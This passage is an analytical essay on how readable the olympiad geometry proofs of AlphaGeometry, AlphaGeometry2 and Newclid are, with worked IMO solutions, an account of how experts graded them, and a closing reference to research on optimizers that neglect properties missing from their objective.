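Traceback can also reveal that a theorem has more premises than it needs. Problem 1 of the 2004 IMO starts from an acute triangle ABC with sides AB and AC of different lengths. The circle with diameter BC meets AB at M and AC at N, and O is the midpoint of BC. The bisectors of angles BAC and MON meet at R. The task is to prove that the circle through B, M and R and the circle through C, N and R share a point on side BC.

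In the version that Trinh and colleagues gave to AlphaGeometry, the two circles meet at R and P, and the goal is to show that P, B and C lie on one line. AlphaGeometry found a proof, and the premises that traceback collected did not include O being the midpoint of BC. The theorem also holds for other positions of O.

A short argument, which need not match AlphaGeometry's line by line, shows why:

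- M and N lie on a circle around O, so OM = ON. The bisector of angle MON is therefore the perpendicular bisector of MN.
- In triangle AMN, the bisector of the angle at A and the perpendicular bisector of MN meet on the circle through A, M and N. So R is on this circle.
- There are now three circles through R. With directed angles, ∠[PB, PR] = ∠[MB, MR] on the first, ∠[MA, MR] = ∠[NA, NR] on the second, and ∠[NC, NR] = ∠[PC, PR] on the third.
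- MB and MA are the same line, and so are NA and NC. Hence ∠[PB, PR] = ∠[PC, PR], and P, B and C lie on one line.

O appears only in the first step, which uses nothing about it except OM = ON.

AlphaGeometry's result generalises the translated theorem but not quite the olympiad problem. The original asks for a point P on the side BC, while the translation asks only for a point on the line BC. Trinh and colleagues note that the more general proof does not guarantee that P is between B and C.

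Traceback can only show that a particular proof doesn't use a premise. A premise that the proof does use may still be unnecessary, because a different proof might avoid it. A reader can also find unused premises by hand, by looking for those that no step of the printed proof cites. This is harder with Wu's method, because triangulation mixes the hypotheses before the program starts to reduce the goal.

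### From facts to sentences

Before printing the selected facts, the program adds the inferences its graph made automatically. Otherwise the reader would have to guess why some lines follow from others.

The final stage is a simple template that turns the formal statements into English. It made the solutions readable for an olympiad expert who did not know AlphaGeometry's language. Chervonyi and colleagues give examples of a similar translation, which they used on AlphaGeometry2's training data:

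- "coll d b c" becomes "d b c are collinear"
- "cong d b d c" becomes "|d b| = |d c|"

Together, these two statements mean that D is the midpoint of BC, which is probably how a person would have written it. The translation never uses the word "midpoint" because it converts one predicate at a time. A template like this cannot group related steps or show the plan of the proof, so the English version is only as clear as the formal proof.

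The translation makes little difference to the language model's performance either. Chervonyi and colleagues trained two models of the same size, one on the formal version of the data and one on the English version, and the models did equally well on IMO problems.

### What Newclid changed

When Sicca and colleagues rebuilt the engine as Newclid, they found that AlphaGeometry's written proofs did not name the rule behind each step. A reader had to work out why each conclusion followed, and sometimes the reason was a built-in function missing from the published list of rules. Newclid prints the rule's number or name and labels the built-in functions.

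Three lines from Newclid's proof of the 2008 six-point problem show the format. The table omits the numbers Newclid uses to refer to earlier facts, and the right-hand column puts each line in plain English.

| Newclid's output | Meaning |
|---|---|
| O₁, B₁, B₂, H are concyclic (r03) ⇒ ∠O₁B₂B₁ = ∠O₁HB₁ | These four points lie on one circle, so the angles at B₂ and H over the segment O₁B₁ are equal. |
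| DF ⊥ EO & DE ⊥ FO (r43) ⇒ FE ⊥ DO | Two altitudes of triangle DEF pass through O, so the third one does too. |
| D is midpoint of A₂A₁ & OD ⊥ A₂A₁ (r22) ⇒ OA₁ = OA₂ | O is on the perpendicular bisector of A₁A₂, so it is equally far from both points. |

A contestant could have written any of these lines. But only about 60 of the proof's 209 steps cite a rule from the list, a theorem about triangles or a calculation with ratios. Most of the others restate an earlier fact. Four steps lead from "AH is perpendicular to BC" to "AH is perpendicular to A₂C", even though A₂ is on BC, so both statements are about the same two lines. Three other steps state that an angle is equal to itself. Newclid needs these because a later step uses an angle that two triangles share, which a person would see in the figure.

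Newclid's labels are not always helpful. For many of the built-in steps, the reason given is the name of a function in the code, such as "why_cong_resolution", and for about ten it is just empty brackets. A programmer could look up the function, but an olympiad student would learn nothing from its name.

Sicca and colleagues also made the order of a triangle's corners an explicit condition in the rules for similar and congruent triangles. They write that proofs will now show this condition, but the 209-step proof in their paper uses similar triangles several times without showing it.

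The original engine could write different proofs of the same problem on different runs, even without the language model. Sicca and colleagues traced this to the random coordinates of the drawing, which can reverse a triangle's orientation and so affect which rules apply. Newclid also lets the user fix the seed, the number that determines these coordinates, so two people can get and discuss the same proof.

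Newclid can also draw the graph behind a proof, with either everything the engine derived or only the facts that traceback selected. The arrows in the drawing show where each fact came from, which a reader of a numbered list has to work out by looking up each reference. They also show which parts of the argument are independent of each other.

### AlphaGeometry2's released solutions

AlphaGeometry2's proof format includes the same kind of information. Each deduction step names its rule and refers to the earlier statements it uses.

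This makes it possible to check a single step without the rest of the proof. Chervonyi and colleagues wrote a program that gives the step's premises to a fresh copy of the engine, allows it to use only the named rule, and tests whether it reaches the conclusion. The program also checks the conclusion against the drawing. They used it on proofs that language models had written without the engine. The models could not produce complete proofs, but most of their steps were valid, and they made very few syntax errors.

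Chervonyi and colleagues' full system solved 42 of the 50 translated IMO problems from 2000 to 2024. They share the Python version of the engine and a file with 27 IMO problems, each with its translation, diagram and solution. They do not share the code for the complete search, which depends on Google's internal infrastructure, so readers can rerun the deductions for the shared problems but cannot repeat the search that found the auxiliary points.

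## What olympiad graders judged

In published evaluations, experienced olympiad graders have marked only five AlphaGeometry solutions, four by the first version and one by AlphaGeometry2. They gave all five full marks. How much this shows about readability depends on what the graders saw and what they were judging.

### Four solutions and one coach

Trinh and colleagues chose the IMOs of 2000 and 2015 because AlphaGeometry had solved both geometry problems in each. They used a template to put the four solutions into English and sent them to the coach of the US team, who has graded olympiads and written books on olympiad geometry. The coach recommended full marks. At seven points each, the two solutions for each year total 14 points out of 42, enough for a bronze medal even with no points on the other four problems.

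Trieu Trinh, the lead author, gave his reasons in *AlphaGeometry* (van Doorn, 2024), a discussion on a Lean users' forum. He wanted extra scrutiny for any claim about olympiad marks, and he had not qualified for the IMO himself.

The procedure was much simpler than the double marking at a real IMO. A single coach recommended the marks, and Trinh and colleagues do not mention a marking scheme. They also do not report any attempt to hide the origin of the solutions, for example by mixing them with contestants' solutions, so the coach presumably knew that a program had written them.

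The four solutions are a small part of the 25 that AlphaGeometry found, but they cover Problem 6 from 2000 and Problem 3 from 2015, two of the three solved problems on which contestants scored lowest. AlphaGeometry's proofs of all three are exceptionally long, so the coach approved at least two proofs that took some patience to read.

Many readers will know the proof of the 2015 problem only from the main figure of Trinh and colleagues' paper. According to the caption, that version is "greatly shortened and edited for illustration purposes", and the full proof is in the supplement. The figure is a fair guide to the idea of the proof, but it is easy to read partly because a person edited it.

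### Chen's comment on the output

Trinh and colleagues do not name the coach in their account of the evaluation, but their description fits Evan Chen, who earned seven points for the 2014 problem about P, Q, M and N. Google DeepMind quoted him when it announced AlphaGeometry, and his comment also appears in the discussion van Doorn started.

Chen called AlphaGeometry's output verifiable and clean. He said earlier AI solutions to proof problems were correct only some of the time and needed human checks, whereas AlphaGeometry's are readable and have a structure that a machine can verify. He contrasted them with the output of a hypothetical program that would use coordinates and produce "pages and pages of tedious algebra calculation". AlphaGeometry instead uses rules about angles and similar triangles, as students do.

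Chen's remark is the most direct expert comment on readability. His picture of a coordinate program is accurate, since one remainder for the six-point problem of 2008 would fill about 80 pages. But he was describing an imaginary program, though real ones had existed for decades, and he does not mention having read any of their output. His own solution in 2014 used coordinates and took three lines, so his objection must be to the amount of algebra rather than to coordinates themselves.

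The comment appeared in the developer's announcement, which was unlikely to include a critical one. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), published six months later, also thanks Chen for helping to evaluate a different system, which reasons in ordinary language. He may still be right, but the judgment of a reader with no connection to the project would be stronger evidence.

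### Solutions that might have lost marks

Full marks for four solutions do not mean that the other 21 would also earn them. One of those 21 solves Problem 2 of the 2002 IMO, which asks for a proof that a certain point is the incentre of a triangle. The problem specifies that a certain angle is less than 120°, and without this condition the point could be an excentre.

Joseph Myers, a two-time IMO gold medallist, raised this problem in the discussion that van Doorn started. He wrote that IMO contestants who did not use the condition to exclude the excentre received at most six points. AlphaGeometry's language could not express the condition, and Myers found nothing like it in the program's solutions. He therefore thought AlphaGeometry should get no more than six points either. Trinh confirmed that the translated problem only requires a proof that the point is an incentre or an excentre.

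The missing step has little to do with readability, because a grader could find every line of such a proof clear and still have to take off a point.

The mathematician Heather Macbeth listed four more problems, in the same discussion, that she would not count as fully solved:

- In Problem 4 from 2003 and Problem 5 from 2004, the original asks for a proof in both directions ("if and only if"), and the translation keeps only one.
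- Problem 5 from 2005 asks for a proof that a certain point exists, and the translation tells the program which point it is.
- Problem 1 from 2008 became two problems, of which AlphaGeometry solved one.

Macbeth also thought the benchmark had left out some problems that the language could probably express. She put the result at about 21 out of 32 instead of 25 out of 30, and still called it impressive. A contestant who proved only one direction of an "if and only if" would not normally receive seven points, so a problem counted as solved on IMO-AG-30 would not necessarily earn full marks at the IMO.

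Myers had a more general concern about non-degeneracy conditions. When he translated an IMO geometry problem and its proof into Lean, most of the work was proving such conditions, but he saw no steps of this kind in AlphaGeometry's printed proofs. Contestants can often leave these steps out too, because the conditions are obvious from the figure, but not always. In Problem 6 from 2023, contestants could lose points for failing to prove that six points do not all lie on one circle.

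Whether a solution loses a point for an omission depends on the marking scheme and on what Myers calls the "case law" that builds up while coordinators mark the scripts. He thought the IMO should publish its schemes so that people who work on AI solvers could assess their own results. Without the scheme, even an expert who finds a gap may not know whether to deduct a point for it.

Myers also found mistakes in the English. One translated statement of the 2002 problem defined D as the centre of the circle through B, A and O, which would be true only if the angle were 120°. Another defined two points, E and F, as the centre of that same circle. Trinh replied that the errors came from the process that generated the document, and that the formal versions were correct. So a person who reads only the English may find a wrong sentence even though the program's proof is right.

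### How Gowers and Myers came to be judges

Google DeepMind arranged in advance how its solutions to the 2024 IMO would be marked. It used AlphaGeometry2 for the geometry problem and AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, for the other five. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes an agreement that Myers and Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medallist and former IMO gold medallist, would act as "independent expert judges" of any solutions the systems produced and mark them under the official IMO rules for awarding points. The paper's description of the protocol gives no other terms, such as whether the judges were paid.

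The developers also consulted the judges about translating the problems. Gowers and Myers were more interested in whether the systems could solve the formal versions than in whether they could translate the problems under contest conditions, so experts translated the problems by hand.

This design was stronger than the one for the first AlphaGeometry. The problems were new, and the developers could not choose afterwards which year to submit. One of the two judges, Myers, had chaired the committee that selected the problems for that IMO. Scientific American reported that the judges applied the same criteria as for human contestants. The two systems together scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal.

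AlphaGeometry2 earned seven of those points on Problem 4, which it solved within 19 seconds of receiving the translation, according to Google DeepMind. Chervonyi and colleagues say Myers awarded the seven points.

### The proof of Problem 4

Triangle ABC has incentre I and sides AB < AC < BC. X is a point on BC, different from C, such that the line through X parallel to AC touches the incircle. Y is a point on BC, different from B, such that the line through Y parallel to AB touches the incircle. The line AI meets the circle through A, B and C again at P. K and L are the midpoints of AC and AB. The task is to prove that ∠KIL + ∠YPX = 180°.

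Angle KIL is hard to find because it combines two midpoints with the incentre. Chervonyi and colleagues point out that angle chasing from the angles of ABC is not enough to find it, and that contestants would typically turn to trigonometry or complex numbers. AlphaGeometry2 added one point, E, on line BI such that ∠AEB = 90°.

The four pairs of similar triangles that Chervonyi and colleagues name in the proof are ABE and YBI, ALE and IPC, AKI and BPY, and ALI and CPX. The version below fills in the steps between these pairs and may not match AlphaGeometry2's proof line by line. The angles of ABC at A, B and C are denoted 2α, 2β and 2γ, so α + β + γ = 90°.

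1. **From Y to AB.** BI bisects the angle at B, and YI bisects the angle between YB and the parallel to AB through Y. Those two angles add up to 180°, so their halves add up to 90°, and triangle YBI has a right angle at I. Triangle ABE has a right angle at E and the same angle β at B. So ABE and YBI are similar, and BY/IY = AB/AE.
2. **From L to P.** Because of the right angle at E, the circle with diameter AB passes through E. Its centre is L, so LA = LE and ∠ALE = 2β. It is a standard fact that P is equally far from B, C and I, and ∠IPC = ∠ABC = 2β because P and B are on the same circle. So ALE and IPC are similar, and AL/CP = AE/CI.
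3. **A pair without E.** Triangles CYI and CIA both have the angle γ at C. The angle of the first at Y and the angle of the second at I are both 90° + β. So they are similar, and IY/AI = CI/AC.
4. **The first half of angle KIL.** Multiplying the ratios from steps 1 and 3 gives BY/AI = (CI/AE) · (AB/AC). By step 2, the first factor is CP/AL, which equals BP/AL. The second is AL/AK, because L and K are midpoints. Hence BY/AI = BP/AK. The angles YBP and IAK between these sides are both α, so BPY and AKI are similar, and ∠AIK = ∠BYP.
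5. **The second half.** Triangles IAE and XCI each have a right angle and an angle γ, so AE/CI = AI/CX. With step 2, this gives AL/CP = AI/CX. The angles LAI and PCX are both α, so ALI and CPX are similar, and ∠AIL = ∠CXP.
6. **The sum.** Adding the two halves gives ∠KIL = ∠BYP + ∠CXP. The points lie on BC in the order B, X, Y, C, so these are the angles of triangle XPY at Y and X. Together with ∠YPX they make 180°.

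E is useful because it belongs to two figures. Its right angle matches the one that the incircle produces at I, which brings in Y and X. The same right angle makes L the centre of a circle through A and E, and only here does the proof use more about L than that it is the midpoint of AB. By this point a reader can see why E helps, but not how anyone would have thought of it. Step 4 is the hardest part to follow because it multiplies several ratios and the reader has to trust that the right ones cancel.

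Chervonyi and colleagues' outline contains a small error. It states that ∠AIL equals ∠CPX, but ∠AIL equals ∠CXP because triangles ALI and CPX are similar. A reader can find the error by matching the triangles' corners in order.

Their outline is a summary for human readers, and they refer to a full solution that Google DeepMind published online. Neither they nor Google DeepMind, in its announcement, states whether the program generated that solution's wording or a person wrote or edited it. They also don't specify which form of the proof Myers marked. His seven points are good evidence that the argument is complete, but they don't show whether the program's own printout is pleasant to read.

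Google DeepMind's announcement also quotes Gowers, who was impressed that the program could find "a non-obvious construction like this". It does not identify the problem he meant. He was praising the discovery of a construction, not how clearly the proof explains it. The same is true of the geometry experts and IMO medallists who, according to Chervonyi and colleagues, see superhuman creativity in many of AlphaGeometry's solutions.

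### Full marks for proofs in Lean

The other solutions from 2024 show most clearly that marks depend little on readability. AlphaProof solved Problems 1, 2 and 6. According to Hubert and colleagues, Lean verified the three formal proofs, and Gowers and Myers then gave each one full points.

A Lean proof is a list of commands that tell the program how to transform the current goal, such as "simplify" or "apply this theorem". Someone who knows Lean can study it, but most IMO contestants could not follow it. It can still earn seven points because it is correct and complete.

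The same reasoning might apply to Wu's method. If a verified program checked every line of an elimination, and someone also dealt with the non-degeneracy conditions, no rule seems to deny it full marks. Judges might still refuse to accept 16,172 terms that they could not check themselves. No published evaluation of AlphaGeometry has tested this.

The coach's recommendation is better evidence of readability than the 2024 marks, because the coach received sentences in English. Unless the coach relied on the program's own checks, an expert could follow four complete proofs, two of them very long, so the proofs can be checked by hand, at least by someone who grades olympiads. The recommendation is much weaker evidence that the proofs are explanatory, because a grader doesn't have to judge that. It also doesn't show how long the reading took, or whether a typical contestant could have done it.

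### The missing comparison

Testing whether AlphaGeometry's proofs are more readable than an algebraic prover's would require the same people to read both. Trinh and colleagues ran Wu's method on the same 30 problems as AlphaGeometry but recorded only whether it succeeded. Neither they, Chervonyi and colleagues, nor Hubert and colleagues report that graders marked the output of Wu's method, compared proofs without knowing their source, or rated any proof on a readability scale.

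Such a comparison could use existing proofs. AlphaGeometry solved 13 of the 15 problems that Wu's method solved in Sinha and colleagues' rerun, so each of these 13 has both a synthetic proof and an elimination. Researchers could add good solutions by contestants, some synthetic and some in coordinates, and put all the proofs in the same plain format. Readers would still recognize some of the eliminations by their style, but they might not be able to tell AlphaGeometry's proofs from a contestant's.

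To test whether a proof can be checked by hand, it would be better to insert a mistake and measure how long readers take to find it than to collect marks out of seven. To test whether the proof explains why the theorem is true, researchers could change one condition of the problem and ask readers to say, without further calculation, whether the theorem would still hold. Someone who had understood the 2004 proof, for instance, should be able to tell that O need not be the midpoint of BC.

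## Where AlphaGeometry's proofs are hard to read

When AlphaGeometry appeared, the Understanding AI newsletter article *A DeepMind AI rivals the world's smartest high schoolers at geometry* described its output as similar to what a human mathematician would write. AlphaGeometry's developers, Trinh and colleagues, were more critical. After examining some notable solutions and failures by hand, they concluded that it works with "a much lower-level toolkit for proving than humans do". In their view, this limits the training data, the number of problems the program solves, and the readability of its proofs.

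The toolkit is low-level. The deduction engine, DDAR, can cite only the theorems on its list of rules, whereas a person can cite any theorem they have learned. The original list does not include the altitude theorem, for example, so DDAR has to derive it again from circles and equal angles whenever a proof relies on it. When angles and ratios become awkward, a person can also switch to a different method, such as complex numbers or inversion, but DDAR cannot.

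### What a change of method saves

Problem 6 from the 2000 IMO shows how much a person can gain by switching methods. In an acute triangle ABC, the altitudes meet BC, CA and AB at H₁, H₂ and H₃, and the incircle touches the same sides at T₁, T₂ and T₃. The task is to prove that the reflections of lines H₁H₂, H₂H₃ and H₃H₁ in lines T₁T₂, T₂T₃ and T₃T₁, respectively, form a triangle whose vertices lie on the incircle.

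With complex numbers, we can take the incircle as the unit circle and write d, e and f for T₁, T₂ and T₃. A bar denotes the complex conjugate, which for a point on this circle equals the reciprocal.

- B is the point where the tangents at d and f meet, which is 2df/(d + f). The perpendicular from B to the tangent at e gives H₂ = e + (df − e²)/(d + f).
- Reflecting a point p in line T₂T₃ gives e + f − ef·p̄. For H₂ the result is w = d(e² + f²)/(e(d + f)).
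- The points fd/e and de/f lie on the incircle, and the line through them has the equation z + d²z̄ = d(e² + f²)/(ef). Substituting w shows that it lies on this line.
- Exchanging e and f shows the same for the reflection of H₃. So the reflection of H₂H₃ passes through fd/e and de/f. The other two lines work in the same way, and the three corners are ef/d, fd/e and de/f.

A reader who knows complex numbers can check this proof in a few minutes. It also identifies the corners, since ef/d is the reflection of T₁ in the bisector of angle A. AlphaGeometry's proof of the same problem is one of its three longest. The US coach could follow it, but for this problem the proof in coordinates is easier to read.

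AlphaGeometry solved Problem 3 from 2015 with three auxiliary points. In the problem, ABC is an acute triangle with AB > AC, and Γ is the circle through its corners. The altitudes meet at H, F is the foot of the altitude from A, and M is the midpoint of BC. The points A, B, C, K and Q are all different and lie on Γ in this order, and the angles HQA and HKQ are right angles. The task is to prove that the circle through K, Q and H is tangent to the circle through F, K and M.

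A contestant who knows inversion can argue as follows:

- Let A′ and Q′ be the points of Γ opposite A and Q. The right angles at Q and K put H on both QA′ and KQ′. If AH meets Γ again at E, it is a standard fact that F is the midpoint of HE and M is the midpoint of HA′. Let N be the midpoint of HQ′.
- The chords AE, QA′ and KQ′ all pass through H, so HA · HE = HQ · HA′ = HK · HQ′. Halving these products gives HA · HF = HQ · HM = HK · HN.
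- An inversion centred at H, followed by a half-turn around H, therefore swaps A with F, Q with M, and K with N. It turns the first circle into the line MN and the second into the circle through A, N and Q. So it is enough to show that this line touches this circle.
- AQA′Q′ is a rectangle, so A′Q′ is parallel to AQ, and so is MN. The lines QA′ and AQ′ are perpendicular to AQ. Since H lies on one and Q′ on the other, their midpoint N is equally far from A and Q. A line through the top of an isosceles triangle, parallel to its base, touches the circle around the triangle.

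According to Google DeepMind, AlphaGeometry's proof has 109 logical steps. The proof above is shorter because it uses general facts about inversion, such as the fact that curves that touch still touch after inversion. DDAR has to derive the same result from the angles and ratios of this particular figure. Both proofs can be checked by hand, but the short one lets the reader see that the tangency comes from the isosceles triangle. The 109 steps may contain an equally good reason, but the format doesn't mark it as more important than the other lines.

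### What the number of steps measures

Google DeepMind doesn't say how it counted the 109 steps. If each step applies one rule to earlier statements, as in AlphaGeometry2's format, the steps vary widely in size. One algebraic step can add up several angle equations, which a person might write out over three lines. Other steps may only restate an earlier fact, as most steps do in Newclid's proof of the six-point problem.

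The 109 steps in the 2015 proof are not equivalent to 109 lines by a contestant, so the count is more useful for comparing AlphaGeometry's proofs with one another. Trinh and colleagues write that training proofs of more than 200 steps are four times as long as the average proof of an olympiad theorem, which puts the average at about 50. They add that the longest training proofs are up to 30 per cent longer than the proof of the hardest test problem. The longest has 247 steps, so the proof of the hardest problem should have about 190. If Google DeepMind counted in the same way, the 2015 proof is about twice the average length and well short of 190 steps.

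Trinh and colleagues also compared the length of each proof with the average score of IMO contestants on the problem. The three solved problems with the lowest scores (Problem 6 from 2000, Problem 3 from 2015 and Problem 6 from 2019) needed the longest proofs, and all three needed auxiliary points from the language model. Trinh and colleagues found no correlation between score and length (coefficient −0.06) for problems on which contestants averaged more than 3.5 out of 7.

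The pattern among the hardest problems is only suggestive, because it is based on three problems. If it is real, AlphaGeometry's proofs are hardest to read for the problems few people can solve themselves, which are the ones where readers would most want a proof. Among the easier problems, the length of a proof is a poor guide to how hard the theorem is for people. A long proof may just mean that the engine's rules are poorly suited to the figure.

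Contestants' scores measure how hard a proof is to find, which is different from how hard it is to read. The inversion in the 2015 problem is hard to think of during an exam, but a well-prepared student can read the resulting proof in ten minutes.

### One point where a person might add two

Auxiliary points can make a proof hard to understand even when every step is simple. Chervonyi and colleagues discuss several examples from AlphaGeometry2. In one of them, Problem 3 from 2013, the excircles of a triangle ABC touch the sides BC, CA and AB at A₁, B₁ and C₁. The centre O₁ of the circle through these three points lies on the circle through A, B and C, and the task is to prove that ABC has a right angle.

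AlphaGeometry2 needs only one extra point, D, the midpoint of an arc of the circle through A, B and C. Chervonyi and colleagues call this choice highly unconventional because it is not symmetric. The proof uses D to show that B, A₁, D and the centre of the excircle opposite A lie on one circle, which is true only if the angle at A is a right angle.

D is described as the midpoint of arc ABC, but the similar triangles and the circle named in the proof require the midpoint of the arc AB that contains C. This can be checked in a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5. With this correction, it is easy to see why D is useful. DA equals DB, the angles DAC and DBC are equal because they stand on the same arc, and AB₁ equals BA₁ by a standard fact about excircles. The triangles DAB₁ and DBA₁ are therefore congruent, so D, like O₁, is equally far from A₁ and B₁.

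The reason for the right angle is still unclear, but considering a second point of the same kind makes it clear. O₁ lies outside triangle A₁B₁C₁, so this triangle has an obtuse angle, say at A₁. Therefore O₁ is the midpoint of the arc BC that contains A. A, B and C also denote the angles of triangle ABC.

- O₁D is perpendicular to A₁B₁. It is also perpendicular to the bisector of the angle at B, because it joins the midpoints of two arcs. So A₁B₁ is parallel to this bisector and makes an angle of B/2 with BC.
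- In the same way, the midpoint of the arc AC that contains B shows that A₁C₁ makes an angle of C/2 with BC. Angle B₁A₁C₁ is therefore 180° − (B + C)/2, or 90° + A/2.
- Angle B₁O₁C₁ equals A, and O₁ is the centre of the circle through A₁, B₁ and C₁. This makes angle B₁A₁C₁ equal to 180° − A/2.

The two results agree only if A = 90°. A reader can check both this proof and AlphaGeometry2's by hand. This one needs a larger figure, but it is more explanatory because the right angle comes from comparing two values of the same angle.

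### Angle chasing instead of the usual methods

Problem 3 from 2014 is about a convex quadrilateral ABCD with right angles at B and D. The line through A at right angles to BD meets BD at H. S is a point on side AB and T is a point on side AD, chosen so that triangle SCT has H in its interior, ∠CHS − ∠CSB = 90° and ∠THC − ∠DTC = 90°. The task is to prove that BD is tangent to the circle through T, S and H.

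According to Chervonyi and colleagues, most contestants used ratios of lengths, trigonometry or inversion. AlphaGeometry2 instead found a proof by angle chasing. The proof uses the centre O of the circle through H, S and T. It adds E, the reflection of S in line OH, and F, G and I, the reflections of H in AD, AB and ST.

The version below uses the same idea without E, and may differ from AlphaGeometry2's proof in other details:

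1. The two angle conditions imply that the circle through C, H and S has its centre on AB, and the circle through C, H and T has its centre on AD. By symmetry, G lies on the first circle and F on the second.
2. G and F are as far from A as H is. The angles BAH and DAC are equal, so AC bisects angle GAF. Hence CG = CF.
3. Since SG = SH, line CS bisects angle GCH, so the reflection of G in CS lies on CH. The reflection of F in CT is the same point, because CF = CG. This point is as far from S as H is, and as far from T as H is, so it must be I. Hence CI = CG = CF.
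4. A, T and C are now the centres of the circles FGH, FHI and FGI. An angle at the centre is twice the angle at the circle, so ∠HTS = ∠HFI = ∠HFG + ∠GFI = ∠HAB + ∠GCS. On the circle through C, H, S and G, the last angle equals ∠GHS.
5. AB is perpendicular to GH, which gives ∠AHS = 90° − ∠HAB − ∠GHS = 90° − ∠HTS. OH makes the same angle with HS, so O lies on AH. Since AH is perpendicular to BD, the circle touches BD at H.

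This proof can be checked by hand, and it is explanatory. The reflections make A, T and C the centres of three circles, and the remaining steps are addition. The proof also shows that steps 1 to 4 don't need H to be on BD, only AH to be perpendicular to BD. Chervonyi and colleagues likewise note that AlphaGeometry2 proved something more general than the problem asked, that OH is perpendicular to BD. So a low-level toolkit does not always lead to an obscure proof, and a contestant who has never learned inversion could follow every step of this one.

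The published outline of this proof also has mistakes. It swaps the circles around T and C, and it places E on a circle around S that does not pass through E as defined. Counting the outlines for 2013 and for Problem 4 from 2024, three of the four solutions that Chervonyi and colleagues discuss in detail have errors in their outlines. These errors do not cast doubt on the proofs themselves. But they show that condensing a machine proof for human readers is difficult even for experts, and that the program's checks do not cover the condensed version.

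### Thirteen extra points

In Problem G7 from the 2009 shortlist, I is the incentre of triangle ABC, and X, Y and Z are the incentres of triangles BIC, CIA and AIB. The problem is to prove that ABC is equilateral if XYZ is. Chervonyi and colleagues did not expect AlphaGeometry2 to solve it.

The proof adds 13 points to the figure. Nine are centres of circles through three points of the figure, such as B, X and C, two are reflections, and two complete equilateral triangles on the segment IZ. Chervonyi and colleagues admit that these points seem "very counter-intuitive" at first. The overall plan is easier to understand. The proof shows that X and Z are mirror images in line BI, partly by constructing the mirror image of Z and proving that it coincides with X. By symmetry, I is then the centre of the circle through X, Y and Z, which leads to AB = AC and, by symmetry again, to the result.

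The phrase "by symmetry" comes from the summary, since DDAR has no rule for symmetry. A contestant can prove one case and say the others are similar, but DDAR would have to derive each one separately.

The computational alternative is shorter than one might expect. Let α, β and γ be one quarter of the angles at A, B and C respectively, so that α + β + γ = 45°.

- The standard formula for the distance from a corner to the incentre gives IX = k cos α, IY = k cos β and IZ = k cos γ, with the same number k each time.
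- Angle YIZ is 90° + β + γ, and angle XIZ is 90° + α + γ. The law of cosines then gives, after some simplification, YZ² − XZ² = k² sin(α − β) · (sin(α + β) − √2 cos γ).
- Both α + β and γ are less than 45°, so sin(α + β) is less than 1 and √2 cos γ is greater than 1. The last factor is therefore never zero, and YZ = XZ only if α = β. The same argument for another pair of sides shows that all three angles are equal.

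A student who knows trigonometry can check these lines without a figure, but they only partly explain the result, because it is hard to see in the figure why the difference factorises so neatly. The mirror images in AlphaGeometry2's proof give a more satisfying reason, but the reader has to get through 13 points to reach them. A person could check each step by hand, but it is much harder to see why those particular circle centres help. Chervonyi and colleagues explain only that the centres produce useful pairs of equal and similar triangles.

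### Are these proofs elegant?

Chervonyi and colleagues call the G7 proof elegant. They also write that AlphaGeometry can offer "rather elegant solutions to hard problems" without advanced machinery, and that these solutions are creative ones people would not normally find. This praise has some merit, because the G7 proof uses only angles and ratios, and mathematicians often value a proof that uses simpler tools than the theorem seemed to need. The 2014 proof is a good example of this.

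However, a proof that uses few tools can still be wasteful in other ways. DDAR lacks techniques such as inversion and has to make up for them with extra points, so an unusual point may be there only because a rule is missing. It isn't clear how many of the 13 points in G7 are there for this reason, but a reader has to keep track of all of them.

A construction that people would not have thought of is also weak evidence of creativity, because a random point would often surprise them too. Random points were enough for the silver-medal result of Duan, Liang and colleagues in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*. That result shows that a program can solve many olympiad problems with points that no person or language model had a reason to choose, though it does not show that random choices would find the proofs of G7 or the 2014 problem.

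AlphaGeometry2's language models do better than chance at suggesting auxiliary points, but they also rely on many attempts. Chervonyi and colleagues tested them on the 26 IMO problems that the full system solved with auxiliary points. The models solved two when they gave only their single most likely answer, without a search, and nine with 32 varied samples per problem. The full system tries many more candidates, and the engine rejects those that don't lead to a proof. Trinh and colleagues reduced the number of candidates that the first AlphaGeometry kept at each stage from 512 to 8, and it still solved 21 of the 30 problems, so its model must often have ranked a useful point near the top.

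AlphaGeometry's proofs do not explain why a point was added. The language model outputs a construction without a reason, and the engine's proof shows only that the construction works. A contestant's solution often has the same gap, since a contestant can write "let D be the midpoint of the arc" without justifying the choice and still get full marks. But a teacher who presents the solution can usually say what suggested D, for example that it is equally far from A₁ and B₁. For AlphaGeometry's points, someone has to work out such a reason afterwards, and Chervonyi and colleagues do not give one for most of the 13 points in G7.

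## Whether the engine or the scoring kept the proofs readable

No part of AlphaGeometry tests whether a person could follow its proofs, so any readability must come from something else. The obvious candidate is the deduction engine, since it writes every step. The best way to test this is to compare AlphaGeometry with programs that have a different engine, a different guide or no engine.

### What each stage rewards

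| Stage | What counts |
|---|---|
| Training the language model | How much probability the model gives to the next token (a word or symbol) in the engine's proofs |
| Searching for auxiliary points | The model's score for a sequence of added points |
| Ending the search | Whether the engine reaches the goal |
| Pruning a finished proof | How small the proof is |
| Comparing versions of the program | How many olympiad problems each version solves |

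The only entry that concerns the reader is the one for pruning, which favours short proofs. The language model doesn't learn from its successes either, since Trinh and colleagues trained it on theorems about random figures, not on its own attempts at olympiad problems. For AlphaGeometry2, Chervonyi and colleagues mention reinforcement learning, which would reward a model for successful attempts, only as future work.

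They also measured how well their models predict complete proofs, but they call this a proxy, partly because the search uses only the auxiliary points from the model's output. So even a model that wrote beautiful deductions would not make the final proof easier to read.

### Why one might expect unreadable proofs

AlphaGeometry's proofs can be read, although a well-known argument suggests they should be close to incomprehensible. The argument is that properties missing from an objective tend to suffer. In *Of myths and moonshine*, a contribution to an online discussion of Jaron Lanier's *The Myth Of AI*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) considers a system that optimizes a function of n variables when its objective depends on only k of them. Such a system, he writes, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", which may be very bad for people who care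 about one of those variables. Readability seems to be one of the variables that AlphaGeometry's objective leaves out.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a version of this claim and give exact conditions for it. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, but the machine's objective includes only J of them, with J < L. The person's utility rises with every attribute, but the attributes compete because a single constraint limits them all together. The machine keeps changing the world, and its objective either reaches the highest value the constraint allows or grows without limit.

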